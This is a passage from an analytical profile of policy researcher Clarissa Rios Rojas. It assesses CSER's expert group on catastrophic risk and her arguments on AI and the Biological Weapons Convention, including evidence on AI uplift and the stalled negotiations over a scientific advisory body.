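| Africa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 31 | 20 |

Twelve of the 31 members came from outside Europe, North America and Oceania, a respectable share in a field where, as the authors point out, most academic research comes from the US and the UK. It was also an improvement on CSER's earlier policy work. *Pathways* lists eight government partners outside the UK, including the United States, Singapore and the European Commission, none of them a lower- or middle-income country.

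The regions listed for the group slightly overstate how many members were based in the Global South, because they seem to record where people came from, not where they worked. Rios Rojas counts towards South America, although she was in Cambridge. Some of the members listed under Asia worked in Tokyo and Singapore, which are hardly part of the Global South. Of the 13 academics, only three worked at universities in the Global South, one each in Brazil, Jamaica and South Africa.

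The regional balance was worse at the most important stages. Fifteen of the 20 people whose answers guided the choice of members came from Europe, North America or Oceania. At the Cambridge workshop, just over half the participants were European. One session there considered how the group's recommendations would fare in the Global South, with only a single participant from Africa present to comment. The best-attended online meetings began at 2 pm in the UK, which is late evening in Tokyo and past midnight in New Zealand, where two members worked.

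The group was broader than its field, but most of its members still came from Europe, North America or Oceania. The 2020 bioengineering scan had similarly leaned towards rich countries.

### Evidence of impact

Almost all the evidence that the expert group worked comes from the group itself. Twenty of the 31 members answered the 2022 survey, which asked whether they had learned about catastrophic risk, met other members outside the meetings or worked with them. People who found the group useful were probably more likely to reply, and the survey did not compare members with similar experts who never joined.

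The collaborations are also hard to credit to the group. According to CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*, members went on to work with UNDRR and the UN Secretary-General's office, among others. But staff from both offices were already members, and some of this work might have happened anyway. *Pathways* advises researchers to consider what would have happened without their involvement, but the 2023 report does not try to do this for the group.

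The grant did not require an answer either. The Templeton World Charity Foundation expected the wider project to produce academic papers, policy reports, two books and media work, all of which CSER could deliver without changing any policy. The 2023 report makes fairly modest claims about what was achieved. It describes an interface as "one tool among many" that above all helps people form new relationships and build trust. That is believable, although there seems to be no outside evaluation of the group.

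The grant ended the month the report came out. The authors appealed for sponsors, but there is no sign that the group continued, and Rios Rojas later left for the UN. An interface is meant to be ongoing, but this one lasted less than two years. Unlike the interfaces of some treaties, such as the UN convention on desertification, CSER's group had no official mandate, so no government was obliged to consider its advice.

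UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) later worked with CSER and the Simon Institute on hazards that could become catastrophic or existential. The participants included Maxime Stauffer, who had been a member of the group, and Paul Ingram, a guest at its second workshop. The group may have helped bring this about, but UNDRR and the ISC had already produced a research framework together in 2021.

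The same caution applies to the UN's first global risk report. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries answered a survey for it, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. The expert group discussed plans for such a report in May 2022, but the Secretary-General had already proposed it in September 2021, a month before the group's first workshop.

By contrast, the language paper has had a small but traceable effect outside its authors' circle. *Multilingualism and international mental health research*, for example, quotes its point that less fluent language does not mean poorer science.

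The expert group took on a problem far too large for 31 people with other jobs. A later brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank network that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, still called international governance of catastrophic risk "not fit for purpose". Some specialists now doubt the model itself. At a workshop in October 2025, UNU-CPR (2025), the UN University's policy research centre, asked "Have we reached peak science-policy interface?" Participants stressed that anyone building a new interface should learn from existing ones.

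For that purpose, the most useful parts of the 2023 report may be its routine details about how members communicated. Members kept in touch by email. The LinkedIn group and the shared Google Drive worked least well because only some members used either often.

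## AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

Most of Rios Rojas's public statements on AI date from her time at the UN and concern the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The treaty's members have a legal duty to keep biology out of warfare, but no permanent body of scientists tells them how biology is changing. CSER's expert group, by contrast, had scientists but no official mandate.

The BWC also has no inspectors or other way to check that members obey it. By contrast, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, visited 200 industrial sites in 2024, according to UNODA, and the organisation can send samples to 33 approved laboratories for analysis. Governments spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected any agreement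 they might produce.

Instead, members exchange annual reports on relevant activities, known as confidence-building measures. In 2024, 113 of the 187 members filed one, the most in any year so far. Members hold a review conference every five years and normally decide by consensus, so one state can block a change that all the others want.

### The argument in the *Bulletin*

Rios Rojas's fullest known statement on AI is "What will be the impact of AI on the bioweapons treaty?", a November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). It presents a joint argument by James Revill, Rios Rojas and Louison Mazeaud, listed in that order. Revill works at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, reposted the English text under the Spanish title *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado*.

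Biological weapons have been hard to make. Past state programmes needed heavy investment and large numbers of scientists, and a programme today would face similar difficulties. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could somewhat reduce the skill that experiments require. They could also help states and other groups obtain materials and plan an attack.

Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other molecules. They could change the kinds of agents used in biological weapons. Earlier weapons often used known agents such as anthrax, but a designed agent might escape conventional detection. AI-generated falsehoods could also mislead investigators during an outbreak or turn people against treatment.

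They argue that the treaty still covers all of this because it bans weapons by their purpose. In their words, "An AI-augmented biological weapon is still a biological weapon." This is a strength, since a fixed list of banned agents would go out of date as soon as someone designed a new agent. But purpose is much harder to observe than an organism. Suppose two laboratories use the same software to design the same toxin, one to develop an antidote and the other a weapon. The treaty allows the first project and forbids the second, though their files and equipment might be identical. The ban therefore depends on judging intent, and the BWC has no agreed way to do that.

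Revill, Rios Rojas and Mazeaud expect more trouble with the practical rules that support the ban. Export controls, for example, require a licence to send sensitive materials and equipment abroad, but design tools are software, and anyone can use the open ones from anywhere. A user would not need a physical shipment or a known dangerous sequence, they point out, because the tool might in theory lead to a new one. Regulators cannot put a sequence on a control list before anyone has seen it. Several countries have taken steps to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but Rios Rojas and her co-authors consider it difficult, technically and politically, to control information worldwide.

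The treaty also requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons at home. The authors say national laws may need amending to cover cloud laboratories, which the 2020 horizon scan also identified. They want protection against the theft of genetic data and the sabotage of laboratories through their computers. They also suggest that companies voluntarily review one another's safety and security procedures. This might spread good practice among careful firms but would not affect those that declined to take part.

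The last part of the article covers AI's benefits. AI could speed up the search for vaccines and give earlier warning of outbreaks, which would help members assist a country under biological attack. It might also help verify compliance, though the authors do not explain how.

The US government later took up the idea of AI verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2025), a critical commentary, says the speech seemed at first to end more than two decades of American opposition to verification. The ambition was more modest by August 2026, when the United States and Germany held a briefing on AI tools for the treaty. The description published by UNODA left some uses until models mature and more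 data is available. The shortage of data may be the harder problem. For instance, software that analyses members' annual reports would have had no reports to analyse from those 74 states.

### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

The *Bulletin* article cites no experiment to show that chatbots make biological weapons easier to develop. Some early warnings relied on demonstrations. In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to the White House. They contained ingredients for a dangerous agent that a chatbot had helped to identify, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026). His demonstration concerned information and materials, which are only part of what developing a weapon requires. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* predicts that AI will help more at some stages than at others, and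 stresses that developers would still have to test repeatedly in the real world.

Hong and colleagues (2026) have since run a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that a chatbot of that generation could not replace training, but weaker evidence that the help was worthless, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, or about the much stronger models that companies released in 2026.

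Much of the public evidence about those models comes from the companies that develop them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a lower risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

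These assessments are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with older models, while a developer has to decide what precautions a newer model needs, often before anyone has run a comparable trial. Companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome, which is a reason to add outside tests.

In August 2026, the Simon Institute arranged for staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to brief diplomats. The institute wrote on UNODA's meeting page that the most advanced AI was "beginning to lower" the barriers of planning and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions). At the same meeting, the chair cited recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

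The article was therefore right to word its claims about skill cautiously, and its concern about design tools looks more pressing than it did in 2024. The size of the danger remains uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting where experts from universities, industry and government found bottlenecks even in how people identify and understand these threats.

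### The case for a scientific body

In her November 2024 slides, Rios Rojas argued that the BWC needs its own source of scientific advice. She cited Covid-19 and the rapid development of AI as reasons the treaty mattered that year. One slide compares the staff numbers of her unit, the ISU, with those of the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the organisation preparing to enforce the ban on nuclear tests.

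The ISU is tiny by comparison. In 2024 it employed ten additional people on fixed-term contracts, but only because some members made voluntary contributions, according to UNODA. It prepared meetings, helped governments with their annual reports and ran a database of requests for assistance, which held 71 requests from 30 states and 28 offers of help at the end of the year. With these duties, it could hardly follow all of biology and AI as well.

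Her best argument is that a scientific body would help states that cannot monitor new research themselves. A large country can ask its own laboratories whether a new design tool matters for the treaty, but a small one may have to rely on what larger countries tell it. She added that independent advice could uncover loopholes and increase trust between members.

She also said that the lack of up-to-date advice had delayed agreement on issues such as the regulation of dual-use technologies. The slides give no example, and the disputes of the next two years were mostly about money, procedure and power. Scientists' advice on what a technology does cannot settle whether one state should have a veto.

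Rios Rojas called the body a "critical first step" and listed suggestions for a longer-term vision, including inspections, networks of laboratories and a platform for sharing information in real time.

Under the draft that governments were negotiating in August 2026, the body would have a Review Group that reports to the members every year and compiles five years of findings for each review conference. Temporary working groups would study particular subjects. The experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and would have to declare conflicts of interest.

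Parts of the plan follow the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which met in May 2024 and recommended a temporary group on AI. The OPCW's head set up the group to begin work in 2025. During the same period, the BWC's members were arguing over whether to have such a board.

The choice of experts raises the same problem Rios Rojas faced when she recruited members for her group at Cambridge. In December 2024 delegates worried that countries without relevant experts would have nobody to nominate and might go unheard, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2024), a civil-society group that publishes daily reports on the talks. These are often the countries that need the advice most. In August 2026 Niger proposed that the membership should reflect fair geographical representation, whereas the draft had asked only for due regard to it. Many states supported the change, but the United States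 did not join the consensus.

### Why the members have not agreed

The 2022 review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. It gave the group seven topics, including verification, and asked it to recommend how to set up two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. The cooperation mechanism would help countries, especially developing ones, benefit from peaceful uses of biology. Negotiators have kept the two closely linked, so a dispute over funding for cooperation can also hold up the scientific advice mechanism.

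In late 2024 the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, tried to speed up the process by proposing that a special conference in 2025 set up both mechanisms provisionally while talks on everything else continued. Until 2027 the scientific body would have advised only on ways to check compliance, so a general review of AI would have had to wait.

On the second-to-last evening of the December session, one state objected to holding the conference before the group had finished all its work. UNODA does not name the state, but the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) identifies it as Russia, which based its objection on a paragraph of the 2022 decisions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading of the text.

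Iran had made a similar point earlier in the session, insisting that "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." This position has some logic, since a state that cares most about verification or trade restrictions loses bargaining power if other states get the parts they want first. But Russia raised its objection only after days of work on the proposal, and other delegations asked why it had waited. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Fifth Session closure* (2024) quotes a furious speech in which Meyer warned that the mechanisms would now "at best" be "born old".

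When talks resumed in August 2025, delegates discussed a model for the scientific body's reports but disagreed about what "consensus" should mean in them, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). By the end of the December session they had agreed on about half of a draft final report. Richard Guthrie, who writes the daily reports, complained in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. Russia's objections to the role of observers had also reduced the treaty's annual meetings to setting dates for the next year.

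An extra session in February 2026 raised the share of text with formal or informal agreement from about 60% to 75%. Delegates still disagreed about who could create the temporary groups and what should happen to their findings. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes a wider dispute about consensus underlying this disagreement. Some states regard consensus as the foundation of cooperation between countries, while others fear that it would let any one government stop the new bodies from acting. States were also split on whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

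Frequent staff turnover made the talks harder. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advisory bodies work. Guthrie thought only a handful of the government delegates present in February 2026 had received that training. The turnover supports Rios Rojas's case for a permanent body and helps explain why the ISU and UNIDIR held two discussions in August on scientific advice and tools for the treaty. One purpose, according to UNIDIR (2026), was to design a lasting advisory mechanism.

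At the start of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally. By the end, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, including annual reports from the scientific body. Russia and Iran were no longer the only obstacles. The United States opposed outside donors for the cooperation fund, a position that could exclude the European Union, and questioned wording on legally binding verification. It also wanted to remove a reference to biosecurity guidelines that China supported. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States did not make clear why it opposed the donors.

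The percentage makes agreement look closer than it was. It is based on word count, and Meyer had warned in February that the remaining parts might be the most difficult. States had also agreed only provisionally, so any of them could withdraw its consent if the whole report failed. Bencini said in August that without a deal the process risked "imploding" and returning to where it had stood in 2021.

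The working group's last scheduled session began on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Even a successful session would only produce recommendations for the 2027 review conference. Meyer wanted that conference to be able to put some of them into effect at once, since the next is not due until 2032.

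### Her other statements on AI

Before she joined the UN, Rios Rojas said little in public about AI. In April 2020, a month after moving to CSER, she took part in a discussion of technology in the pandemic. According to the notes in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The uses and misuses of technology during the COVID19 crisis* (2020), she praised the use of existing technologies to deal with shortages of equipment and tests and to help produce vaccines. Another speaker, Ricardo Chavarriaga, made the remarks about AI, including its use to track the virus and diagnose patients.

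In 2022 she listed misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, among catastrophic risks. At the UN she has again addressed the misuse of AI in biology. UNODA organised the August 2026 outbreak simulation with AI Safety Asia. The exercise required no technical background and ended with a discussion of what it meant for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Her known publications contain very little on misaligned AI or on how governments should regulate AI companies. The *Bulletin* article comes closest to addressing regulation, with proposals for national laws and voluntary review within industry. It does not discuss whether developers should have to test their models for biological risks before release, or what should happen when a model fails the tests.
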